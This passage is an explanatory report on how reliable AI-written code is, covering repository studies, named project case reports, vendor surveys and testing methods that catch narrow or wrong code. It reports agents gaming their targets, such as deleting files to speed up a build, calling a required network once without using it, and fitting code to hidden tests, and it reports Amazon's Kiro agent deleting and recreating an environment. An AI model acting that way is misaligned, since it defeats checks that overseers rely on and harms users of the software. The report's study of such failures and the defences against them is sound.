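Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but agents' lines received corrective changes, such as bug fixes and reverts, at a 46% higher rate. A project also needed more corrective work, some of it by human developers, in months after agents had contributed a larger share of its code.

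This result depends on correctly classifying why each commit was made. Xia and Miller used keyword rules and a language model for the unclear cases. Their labels closely matched one researcher's labels on 100 commits. But Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, from 215 projects in AIDev, and found that the result changed with how commits were classified. Labels from keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while labels from language models agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other.

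Keywords can mislead, as a comparison in the group's earlier work shows. The main analysis there matched only whole words. When the rules also matched parts of words, "auth", a keyword for preventive work such as security, matched "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. As a result, 30% of the changes to agents' code seemed preventive, compared with 19% for people's code, and the overall difference in the reasons for changes was about twice as large as with whole-word matching.

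The results for Devin depended just as much on the statistical method. Rahman and colleagues made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human-written code across projects. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 comparisons showed that later commits changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code. But lines in the same project often change together. Deleting a 1,000-line file in one commit is a single decision, and counting it 1,000 times makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. When the analysis accounted for this, only three comparisons still showed a difference, no more than random labels would produce.

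The results were more consistent for agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot, whose lines tended to last longer than people's under nearly every choice of method. *Will It Survive?* (2026), the group's earlier analysis of the same code, found the same even among pull requests for the same type of task in the same project. This is evidence against the idea that projects quickly discard agents' code. It is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because a faulty line can also last if nobody runs it in the case where it fails.

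## Case reports from named projects and surveys of software teams

Studies of many repositories can count repairs and reverts but seldom explain how a particular fault came about. Developers who write about a single project can explain this, though the projects they choose may not be typical. Surveys can cover companies whose code is private, but they record what people remember and believe about that code.

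### Shopify's Liquid

Liquid is an open-source template engine from Shopify, which hosts online shops. A template is page text that contains placeholders, such as `{{ product.title }}` for a product's name, and instructions, such as `{% if product.available %}`, which controls whether the text after it appears. Liquid parses a template to work out its structure, then renders it by filling in a shop's data.

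In March 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a coding agent to make Liquid faster. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, describes the method as a variant of "autoresearch", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had released for improving the code that trains a small language model. The agent tries one idea at a time. Each version had to pass Liquid's 974 unit tests before a benchmark timed it on a real shop theme (a set of templates). About 120 experiments led to a pull request with 93 commits.

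Parsing and rendering the theme took 7,469 microseconds before the changes and 3,534 after them, according to Ubirata Online (2026). The number of allocations (objects created in memory) fell from 62,620 to 24,530. Lütke announced this as "53% faster" with 61% fewer allocations. A 53% cut in time means Liquid ran about 2.1 times as fast on that theme. In the same post, which Shopify's engineering blog quotes, he called the result "probably somewhat overfit".

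Luck probably explains little of this gain. Choosing the best results from 120 noisy timings can exaggerate an improvement, but allocation counts vary much less between runs than timings do. The more important question is how much of the gain carries over to other templates.

### Which changes would help other templates

One change rewrote the tokeniser, the part of Liquid that cuts a template into plain text, gaps and tags. It replaced a general-purpose pattern matcher with a direct search for the character that opens the next marker. The new search is about 40% faster and cut parsing time by about 12%. Every template goes through the tokeniser, so this gain should be widespread.

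jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, retimed this step on another machine. It took 376 microseconds in the released version of Liquid, 219 in Lütke's and 196 in a tokeniser that jg-rp had written along similar lines. The speed-up is therefore real, but it depends on how a site runs Ruby, the language Liquid is written in. These timings used YJIT, an optional component that translates Ruby code into machine instructions while a program runs. Without YJIT, Lütke's tokeniser did not beat the simpler one in an older version of Liquid.

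Another change removed a slow step that Liquid had repeated for each of the theme's 878 tags. This should speed up templates with many tags but will do little for those that are mostly plain text.

The change that looks most like overfitting stores the text of every integer from 0 to 999 in advance, so that Ruby does not create a new string whenever a template prints one of these numbers. This saves 267 allocations each time the benchmark renders its theme. It would also help pages that print quantities or item counts, but not pages that print long product numbers. The stored strings resemble the table of 31 leap years, but they account for very little of the result (267 of the 38,090 allocations saved, or 0.7%, if both counts refer to one run of the benchmark).

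How the benchmark combines parsing and rendering probably matters more. *Performance* (cpakman, 2026), a smaller rival patch, reports that the unmodified engine spent 6,426 microseconds parsing the theme and 1,557 rendering it, so parsing made up 80% of the score. The patch cut parsing time by 14% and rendering time by 3%, which reduced the total by almost 12%. In a program that parses each template once and renders it 100 times, the same patch would save only about 3%, and Lütke's parsing changes would also matter much less.

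Fitting code to one workload can still make sense for someone who runs only that workload. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes a text-matching engine that is slower overall than the standard one for the programming language Rust, but argues that specialising such an engine could be worthwhile in some cases. Language models have made specialised code much easier to write. Liquid is a weaker candidate for specialisation because it has to serve many different shops.

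### Rival patches and an unmerged pull request

Willison credits the 974 tests with making the experiment possible. They catch many errors, but hand-written scanning code can differ from the pattern it replaces in ways that a test suite misses.

The rival patch from cpakman also replaces pattern matching with hand-written code. A review by several AI agents found three correctness errors in it, which cpakman then fixed. One version accepted hyphens in tag names, although the original pattern stops reading a name at a hyphen. The patch is nevertheless described as "zero risk" in unusual cases, because the old code takes over whenever the new code gives up. But the old code never runs if the new code misreads a tag and carries on, as it could with a hyphen. This shows that this kind of rewrite is prone to such errors, though it does not show that Lütke's version has the same ones.

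Shopify had not merged Lütke's pull request by May 2026, according to Ubirata Online. The two rival patches were also unmerged in May. In June, the newest Liquid release listed by Ecosyste.ms was still 5.12.0, the version jg-rp had used as the baseline. According to Ubirata Online, the developer Josh Moody called the code quality "just bad" and criticised news outlets for repeating the 53% figure without reading the pull request. Willison, however, found the gain impressive for a codebase that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years.

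### When the fastest version does less

A second Shopify case shows why a person may have to sort the results. David Cortés, the engineer who wrote the tool Lütke used, first tried it on the 19.1-second build of Polaris, Shopify's library of interface components. The tool kept changes that sped up the build and discarded those that slowed or crashed it.

Under that rule, the agent sometimes deleted large numbers of files, which made the build faster because there was less to build. It also found real waste, including a step that prepared files the next step ignored and another that processed all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. Cortés discarded the hacks and kept the useful changes, which made the build 65% faster. Both the hacks and the useful changes saved time by removing work, so a faster build was not evidence that the removed work was unnecessary.

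Adding a check does not always help. Ubirata Online reports that a researcher asked an agent to train a neural network to play Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. The agent instead wrote an ordinary search program, which won 99.3% of its games without using a network. When the researcher added a check that the program called the network, the agent called it once and did not use its output. The software company Langfuse used autoresearch to improve a set of instructions for AI agents and concluded in *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) that the choice of target mattered more than the optimisation method.

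### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a much larger project in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Each agent chose a task, edited its own copy of the code, merged the others' changes, then started another task in a fresh session. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried and can build the Linux kernel.

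Near the end of the project, the agents began to break existing features frequently when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding automatic test runs and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking existing code. In the final assessment, Carlini still wrote that new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing functionality, so it is unclear how much the stricter rules helped. Carlini does not report the number of regressions, so the project cannot be compared with the rates measured in BOBA-Bench.

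The way the agents ran their tests may have let some regressions through. To save time, the default setting ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, with a different sample for each agent. If a change breaks a single test, an agent with a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of 16 independent samples contains that test is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81%

With 1% samples, it is about 15%. When another agent's sample contains the test, that agent has to work out whose change was responsible.

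Building the Linux kernel exposed errors that smaller tests had not. To locate them, Carlini had most of the kernel's files compiled with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. Some files worked separately but failed as a pair, much like the SpecBench programs whose features failed only in combination.

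The test results also don't show two limits. The compiler's programs are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. The compiler also calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Even so, the compiler was a substantial achievement for early 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

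### A database that read every row

In March 2026, a developer reported a more extreme performance fault in a language model's rewrite of the database SQLite. The rewrite passed its own tests and gave correct answers, but it took about 20,000 times as long as SQLite to look up a row by its primary key, the number that identifies the row.

SQLite stores the rows of a table in a tree ordered by row number, so finding one row among 100 takes about seven comparisons. When a table's primary key is an integer, SQLite uses it as the row number and can search the tree for it directly. The rewrite contained a working tree search, but its query planner did not treat the primary key as the row number, so it read every row instead.

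With 100 rows, that is about 14 times as many comparisons, so most of the slowdown must have come from other work the rewrite repeated on every query.

### Outages linked to AI tools

The best-known cloud failure of this period, at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025, disrupted a large number of websites and apps but did not come from generated code. Amazon traced it to the automated system that maintains the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database. One copy of the system was running late and replaced the current addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted that set as out of date, which left the database with no address.

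A smaller AWS outage in December 2025 did involve a coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that any other tool could have caused the same problem. It also said the outage affected only a cost-reporting service in one region of China.

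In March 2026, the newspaper reported that Amazon had called a meeting of engineers about a series of outages in its retail business, and that an internal note had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a cause. In December, the agent carried out the deletion, and the permissions allowed it to. That case would count as an outage involving an AI tool, but not as a failure of generated code. Weak review could add to either count. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people relied on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code, but that is one person's impression of a very large company.

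### Who paid for the surveys and who answered

Surveys report far more incidents than the press does. In the most widely quoted survey result from autumn 2026, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites the figure from a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The 300 respondents were senior leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software on complex codebases, so they do not represent software teams in general.

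The managers also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. These are estimates of other people's time, and there is no figure from before AI tools to compare them with. The survey also found that 93% of them said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the cause of a problem. This concerns errors in using AI to investigate failures, and a person may have written the code that failed.

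LocalStack, which sells software for testing cloud applications on a developer's own machine, ran its survey with Dimensional Research in September (LocalStack, *Take the Quiz*). The 309 respondents were developers and managers at large enterprises (LocalStack, *State of AI in Cloud Development 2026*, 2026). *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54% said they encountered more bugs in AI-generated code. Developers were more worried about bugs than managers were, which matters for Undo's survey because only leaders answered it.

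Other companies published similar figures earlier or without a clear survey date, including Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026), New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) and Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026).

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders | 81% had an AI-linked incident in six months |
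| LocalStack | Cloud testing tools | 309 developers and managers | 54% meet more bugs in AI-generated code |
| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 US engineers and leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related incident |
| New Relic | Monitoring tools | Technology leaders | 78% report more incidents |
| Lightrun | Tools for debugging live systems | 200 operations leaders | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

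Every sponsor sells something that would help with the problem it reports. This affects which questions a sponsor asks and which results it publicises, though it doesn't make the answers false. New Relic's respondents, for instance, mostly rated AI-generated code above human code at review, a result much more favourable to AI-generated code than the problem the company emphasised.

### Why these answers cannot give a failure rate

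The 81% is the share of organisations with at least one incident, and large organisations make a great many changes. Suppose that each company made n AI-assisted changes in six months, and each change had the same independent chance p of causing an incident. The share of companies with at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

If n is 100, a share of 81% means that p is about 1.6%. If n is 10,000, p is about 0.017%, or one incident in 6,000 changes. The survey result fits either rate equally well.

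Even if n were known, the result would need a comparison with human-written code. Most large companies have outages whether or not they use AI. If AI tools help with 60% of changes and are involved in 60% of incidents, AI-assisted changes are no riskier than other changes, but nearly every company would report an AI-linked incident.

Incidents can rise because a team is producing more code, even if the code is no less reliable. In LocalStack's survey, 65% of respondents said their teams produced at least twice as much code as before. If a team doubles its output and has 50% more incidents, each change has become 25% less likely to cause one. Users still experience more failures, though, and may care more about that than the rate per change.

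Respondents also have to decide what "linked to AI" means, and the Amazon cases show that informed people can disagree even about a single outage. A leader may count an incident because an agent wrote the faulty line, because somebody used an AI tool during the same project, or because a colleague blamed AI at the time. The total can therefore include faults in human-written code and omit faults in code that nobody recognised as generated.

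Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on about two years of data from systems that track code changes, tests and incidents, so it doesn't depend on people's memory. As AI use grew, monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per merged pull request more than tripled, according to a Faros article, *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*. These figures are hard to reconcile. If both were calculated from totals for the same teams, merged pull requests would have had to fall by almost half. Faros may have averaged the ratios of different teams, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could strongly affect the result.

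Faros cautions that one pull request can be linked to several incidents and that not every incident comes from the latest merge. Its ratio therefore cannot show how often an AI-written change causes a failure. Measuring that would require tracing each incident to the change that caused it, ideally without knowing who or what wrote the change, and then dividing the number of incidents caused by AI-written and human-written changes by the number of changes of each kind. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues came closer by tracing repairs in public projects back to the pull requests that made them necessary.

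## Testing practices that catch narrow or wrong code

Most of the faults described so far got past the tests that came with the code. Other ways of testing can find them, though each finds only some kinds. Three faulty versions of the leap-year function show the differences:

- The short rule, `year % 4 == 0`, is wrong for 1900, 2100 and 2200.
- The one-year patch adds an exception for 2100 to the short rule, so it is still wrong for 1900 and 2200.
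- The lookup table is right for every year but fast only for 2000 to 2030.

All three pass the project's existing tests, which cover 2023, 2024 and 2000.

### Tests the agent cannot see or edit

A project can keep some tests on a server the agent can't access. When the agent submits a patch, the server restores the original test files and runs both the visible and hidden tests. If the hidden tests cover 1900 and 2200, the short rule and the one-year patch both fail, but the lookup table still passes.

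Restoring the test files stops an agent from passing by changing a test, but it can still fit its code to particular expected answers unless the files are hidden. A simpler safeguard is to make a file read-only and record its checksum, a short value computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, protected their scoring script this way while an agent repeatedly revised their software to raise the software's score. The agent could still fit its changes to the ten tasks used for scoring.

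The evidence for hidden tests comes from benchmarks, not from teams that have adopted them. In SpecBench, hidden tests exposed a "compiler" that looked up stored answers.

The main drawback of hidden tests is that an agent learns little from a failure it cannot see. A bare verdict still helps. In BOBA-Bench, a single message that verification had failed raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But an agent that receives repeated verdicts can fit its code to the hidden tests. When Ahmed and colleagues told a model only whether its code had passed, 13 of the 18 patches that eventually passed were still wrong according to a separate set of tests. To reduce this risk, a team can limit the number of attempts, or, once a hidden test has caught an error, move it to the visible suite and write a new one. Hidden tests also do harm if they require something the task description leaves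 out, because the agent cannot find out what it got wrong.

### Stating a rule and generating the inputs

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every valid input. A library generates the inputs, and when one fails, it searches for a simpler input that fails too. In Hypothesis, the usual library for Python, two such tests for the leap-year function look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

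@given(st.integers(min_value=1600, max_value=9999))
def test_calendar_repeats(year):
    assert is_leap(year) == is_leap(year + 400)

@given(st.integers(min_value=1600, max_value=9999))
def test_97_leap_years(start):
    assert sum(is_leap(y) for y in range(start, start + 400)) == 97
```

The calendar repeats every 400 years, but the short rule passes a test for this repetition because 400 is divisible by 4. The one-year patch fails the test only for 1700 and 2100. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and 100 random draws from these 8,400 years would include either of those years only about 2% of the time.

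The other test uses the fact that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The short rule gives 100 and the one-year patch gives 99 or 100, so both fail on the first input. Writing a good test of this kind therefore depends mostly on choosing a property that wrong programs violate. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sorting function in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass a function that loses some elements.

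Developers have long found it hard to think of good rules for property-based tests, and language models now write them. Naziri and colleagues had an agent write such tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of them as new bugs and rejected three. Another 44 matched bugs that others had reported independently, and the rest await a reply. Many people already test these mature programs, so the method clearly finds faults that other testing misses. It works less well when the behaviour being tested is hard to observe. For example, the scheduling program cronie reveals how it has read a line of its settings only when a test exceeds one of its limits.

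In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write property-based tests for 25 applications built by agents and found 169 probable bugs. In a photo-sharing application, following a public account should take effect at once. The test tried this for two accounts with six different histories, and it failed for one history. If a request was still pending from when the account had been private, the follower stayed in the queue for good. In a GitHub clone, two people saved changes at the same moment and the application reported success to both, but one of the changes was missing from the history. Another copy of Opus 5 judged which failures were real bugs. The researchers checked 25 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.

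Tests with generated inputs can miss faults that chosen examples catch, so it is useful to have both. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet write property-based tests, which use generated inputs, and example-based tests for 16 faulty solutions to short exercises. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The property-based tests missed one fault that appears only at zero and below, because the model had set the library to generate numbers from 1 upwards. They took 2.4 times as long to run, which on such small programs meant 2.5 seconds instead of one. The model made mistakes less often in the property-based tests. The researchers had to discard 7 of 146, compared with 48 of 468 examples, and many of the discarded examples had the wrong expected answer.

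### Running old and new code on the same inputs

When a change is supposed to leave behaviour alone, the old code can supply the expected answers. This is differential testing. If an agent tidies the correct leap-year function and ends up with the short rule, a short loop finds the damage:

```python
for year in range(1, 10000):
    assert new_is_leap(year) == old_is_leap(year)
```

The two versions disagree on 75 of these years, starting with the year 100, and the comparison finds them without anyone having to think of testing century years. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged speed-ups, a comparison of this kind also exposed undeclared changes in behaviour in 14 of them. Xu and colleagues did something similar for compilers, using altered test programs and the proof tool Alive2.

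The founder of Ladybird, an open-source web browser, used this method for a much larger change in early 2026 and described it in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026). Kling set out to move part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. That part of the engine reads a script, builds a tree of its structure and turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling directed Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts and required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte.

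The port took about two weeks and came to 25,000 lines. It caused no regressions in the 52,898 tests of test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, or in Ladybird's own 12,461 tests. Kling then browsed the web with both versions processing every script, and checked that their output matched. This tested the port on many real scripts that no test author had chosen. Requiring identical bytecode is also stricter than requiring correct results, because it exposes differences that would only matter later.

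The method has drawbacks. To match the old bytecode, the Rust code had to imitate the structure of the C++ code, and Kling acknowledges that a Rust programmer wouldn't normally write it that way. Someone also has to keep the old version working. In March the project deleted about 20,000 lines of the old C++ code, according to Ladybird (2026), so developers can no longer compare later changes with a working, maintained version.

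Differential testing also preserves old mistakes. If the C++ version misread some unusual script, an identical port will too. The method offers little help with new features, since the old leap-year function can't provide an expected result for the text "2024", and it doesn't suit a complete redesign. When Ladybird rewrote its engine for regular expressions (text patterns) from scratch that same month, the developers checked it with tests imported from two other browser engines.

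### Planting faults to see whether the tests notice

Mutation testing measures the tests rather than the code. A tool makes small changes to a program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests have missed a fault. Here are four mutants of the correct leap-year function:

| Planted change | Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 | With a test for 2100 added |
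|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole century rule | Miss it | Catch it |
| Treat every century year as ordinary | Catch it | Catch it |
| Replace 400 with 200 | Miss it | Miss it |
| Replace 100 with 50 | Miss it | Miss it |

The first mutant is the short rule, so the suite needs a test for a year like 2100. The third treats 2200 as a leap year, so the suite also needs a test for that year, which would expose the one-year patch too. No test can catch the fourth, because any year divisible by both 4 and 50 is also divisible by 100, and the altered function therefore gives the same answer for every year. Identifying such equivalent mutants takes time, and running a one-minute suite on a thousand mutants takes almost 17 hours of computing.

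Language models can plant faults that resemble real misunderstandings, a method Yu and colleagues used to strengthen the tests in SWE-ABS. A similar system at Meta, called ACH and described by Foster, Gulati and colleagues in 2025, planted privacy-related faults in the company's Android code and wrote 571 tests to catch them. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they were shown but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate shows that engineers found the tests useful, but it doesn't measure how many real faults the tests later prevented.

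A test suite that catches many mutants may still be poor at catching a model's own mistakes. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests would trigger. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program gives a different result from a correct one. Suites chosen to catch as many mutants as possible triggered 32% of these faults on average, compared with 33% for suites chosen to run every line and 39% for those chosen to take every branch.

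Mutation testing treats the current program as correct. Suppose a project's code counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and a test expects 2100 to be one. If a mutation tool changes the 4 to an 8, the test fails and is therefore rated as a good test, although 2100 is not a leap year.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

A test that triggers a fault still misses it if the test expects the faulty answer. The suites chosen by Hamidi and colleagues triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%, because most of the expected answers were wrong. These figures overstate the problem because the sample contains only hard faults, and half of the requests used to produce the code were deliberately made vague or incomplete. Still, the gap between triggering and detecting faults is very large, and adding more test inputs would not close it.

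Tests catch far more mistakes when they are written independently of the code. Suppose a model misreads the century rule for leap years in 10% of its attempts. If it writes the tests without seeing the code, and its mistakes are independent, the code and tests will both contain the misreading 1% of the time. If it copies the expected answers from the code, both will contain it 10% of the time, and the tests will never catch it.

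Models can copy bugs from the code into the tests they write for it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 11 models Java methods containing real bugs and asked for tests. They counted a test as misguided if it passed on the buggy code and failed on the corrected code. One method was meant to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but the buggy version returned "not equal" when Java stored them in different ways. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Tests written from buggy code were misguided more often, and exposed the bug less often, than tests written from the corrected code.

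One proposed remedy is to have the model first describe what the method is meant to do, then write the tests from that description alone. This produced fewer misguided tests and caught more bugs, without more false alarms on correct code. Adding the description while keeping the code in the prompt helped little. However, the model still writes the description from the buggy code. If that code checks for leap years with only `year % 4 == 0`, the model has to add the missing century rule itself.

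A written specification can include requirements that the code omits. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this matters on small Python functions. One model wrote a function from a short request. Without seeing the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests either from the same request, with an instruction to cover invalid and unusual inputs, or from a full list of rules. After repairs, the function was correct 38 percentage points more often with tests based on the rules. Those tests never rejected a correct function, while tests based on the request rejected correct functions 33% of the time.

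More tests did not make up for the missing rules, even when the researchers combined eight separate suites. The format of the rules made little difference. In one comparison, tests based on the rules caught all 30 bugs, and tests based on an ordinary paragraph with the same content caught 27. Tests that the model planned without the rules caught two.

The researchers chose requests that left out important cases, so these tasks favour specifications. The model that wrote the code never saw the full rules and might have made fewer mistakes with them. The rules made no difference on eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part. But the gain was the same whether the code came from Sonnet itself or from a smaller or larger Claude model, which suggests that using a different model to write the tests helps less than giving the test writer better information.

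Shukla and colleagues found that testing from specifications finds different bugs than testing from code alone. They ran two versions of their tester on the same 25 applications. One wrote its rules from the requirements before reading the code, while the other was given only the code.

| Rules written from | Tests | Probable bugs found | Found by this version alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements, then the code | 566 | 126 | 56 |
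| The code only | 1,384 | 113 | 43 |

The tester working from the requirements mostly found features that did not work as promised, while the one working from the code more often found crashes on malformed input, such as an invalid quantity in a shopping cart. Requirements seldom cover such input. The two testers also had different instructions, so their starting points may not explain the whole difference in what they found.

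A bug in a chat application shows the risk of relying on the code alone. The requirements allow a member to remove another member of equal rank. The server allowed this, but the application hid the button for it. Both testers noticed the contradiction, but only one had the requirements. The other proposed changing the server to block the removal, which would have made the code consistent but violated the requirements.

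Coverage, the share of the code that tests run, is a common but unreliable way to judge generated tests when the code may be faulty. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage measured on buggy code is a poor guide to whether the tests will expose the bug. A person learns more by checking the tests' expected answers against the requirements, which for the leap-year function means reading a few lines.

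### Choosing which tests to run after each change

Running the full test suite after every change is the safest way to catch regressions, but this may take hours in a large project, and an agent usually runs only the tests near the code it edited. Suppose a loan calculator calls a function for counting days, which calls `is_leap`. If an agent simplifies `is_leap` to check only whether the year is divisible by 4, the tests beside it still pass, but a test in the loan calculator's folder for a repayment due in March 2100 fails.

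TDAD, a tool by Alonso and colleagues, helps an agent find the tests related to the code it changes. It reads a Python project and records which functions call one another, which files import others and which tests probably belong to which code. It then writes a plain text file listing the tests connected to each source file, including those connected through up to three calls. The agent gets a 20-line instruction to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair anything it has broken.

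Researchers tried giving a coding agent a list of related tests on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using a small open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. They also tried telling the agent to write tests before the code, as in test-driven development, without giving it the list.

| Setting | Patches submitted | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke at least one test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
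| No help | 86 | 562 (6.08%) | 26 | 31 |
| Told to write tests first | 75 | 799 (9.94%) | 25 | 31 |
| With TDAD | 74 | 155 (1.82%) | 25 | 29 |

Alonso and colleagues' figures for individual tasks do not firmly support their conclusions that TDAD cut regressions by 70% and that only telling an agent to write tests first made them worse. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests with TDAD. On one, the unaided agent broke all 322 tests, while the agent with TDAD broke 12. On the other, the unaided agent broke all 80 tests, and the agent with TDAD submitted nothing. In the tests-first setting, three patches that broke every test account for 603 of the 799 failures. The number of patches with a regression was almost the same in all three settings.

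The researchers suggest that long instructions left the small model less room for code, and that larger models may not have this problem. They also tested a second small model on 25 tasks. It solved eight with TDAD and six without it, and caused no regressions in either case. Running related tests is still sensible and takes little time, but this experiment is too small to show how much it helps. TDAD also cannot follow calls that are determined only at run time, so a project still needs a full test run before it merges a change.

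### Timing old and new code

The lookup table would pass every test described so far, because none of them measures speed. Speed is hard to measure reliably, as two classic results reviewed by Qi and colleagues show. Georges and colleagues showed in 2007 that reporting the best or the average of a few runs can reverse a comparison between Java programs. In 2009, Mytkowicz and colleagues found that irrelevant details of the setup can turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown, such as the order in which a build tool joins the parts of a program or the amount of text in the settings that the operating system passes to the program.

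The order of the runs matters too. Suppose a new version is 5% faster, but the computer heats up and slows by 10% halfway through the experiment. If all the old runs come first, the new version will take 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times as long and look 4.5% slower. Alternating between the versions spreads the slowdown over both. Laaber and colleagues found in 2019 that they could detect a 10% slowdown on rented cloud machines only by running both versions on the same machine in random order.

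Repeating a run does not remove an error that comes from the setup, because the setup stays the same each time. A careful test of the leap-year function would therefore go like this:

1. Build the old and new code in the same way, and run them in random order on one machine.
2. Repeat until the uncertainty is much smaller than the claimed gain, then rebuild both versions and measure again.
3. Time ten dates, ten thousand and a million, since a change can help at one size and hurt at another.
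4. Include dates that nobody used while tuning the code, such as those from the nineteenth century.
5. Add a test that fails on the old code.

Step 4 exposes the lookup table, which is no faster than the old code on nineteenth-century dates. Step 5 guards against tests that would also pass on the unfixed code, as most tests in the merged speed-ups did. Time limits are unreliable for catching slow code, because a strict limit fails on a busy machine and a generous one lets slow code through. Counting the work the code does is more reliable. The old leap-year function builds a calendar for each date, so a test can run the function on nineteenth-century dates and require that it build no calendars. The old code and the lookup table both fail this test, while a version with three divisibility checks passes on any machine.

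In a 2018 study by Laaber and Leitner, cited by Qi and colleagues, the performance tests of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours to run. Few projects could run such a suite after every change. Projects could instead run the counting tests each time and save the full timings for changes meant to speed up the code.

### Machine-checked proof

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every input. A programmer or a model writes a specification in a formal language such as Lean or Dafny, along with the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted checker then verifies each step. It rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof.

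Someone does have to read the specification, because it can be incomplete or wrong. Suppose it requires only that a century year is a leap year exactly when it is divisible by 400. The short rule and the one-year patch both fail this requirement. A function that returns `year % 400 == 0` meets it but treats 2024 as an ordinary year, because the specification covers only century years. If the model that wrote the short rule also writes the specification, it may define leap years as those divisible by 4. The checker will then accept a valid proof that the short rule meets the specification. Even a specification that defines the right answer for every year does not cover speed, so the lookup table could pass as well.

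In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported that ordinary language models, given a formal specification, wrote a program and its proof successfully 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean, though the tasks differed between languages. These figures are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. Because the models were given the specification, the rates do not measure how well a model turns a user's request into one.

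Agents have since built larger verified programs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes tests of two compilers, Axon and ACDC, that coding agents wrote in full. The design includes a checker, itself proved correct, that examines a certificate for the compiler's work. Random tests and automated code audits still found defects, as well as cases where the checker rejected a certificate. A repair agent fixed all of them and updated the proofs where necessary, and the repairs showed no sign that the agents had gamed their targets. Even these compilers therefore still needed testing, and most everyday software has no formal specification to start from.

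## Code review: what it finds in passing code and how to organise it

Tests and proofs check only what somebody has written down. A reviewer can also notice an untested requirement, or a design that will cause trouble later. But reviewers reject patches over taste too, so a rejection is weaker evidence of a fault than a failed test is.

### Maintainers reading patches that had passed

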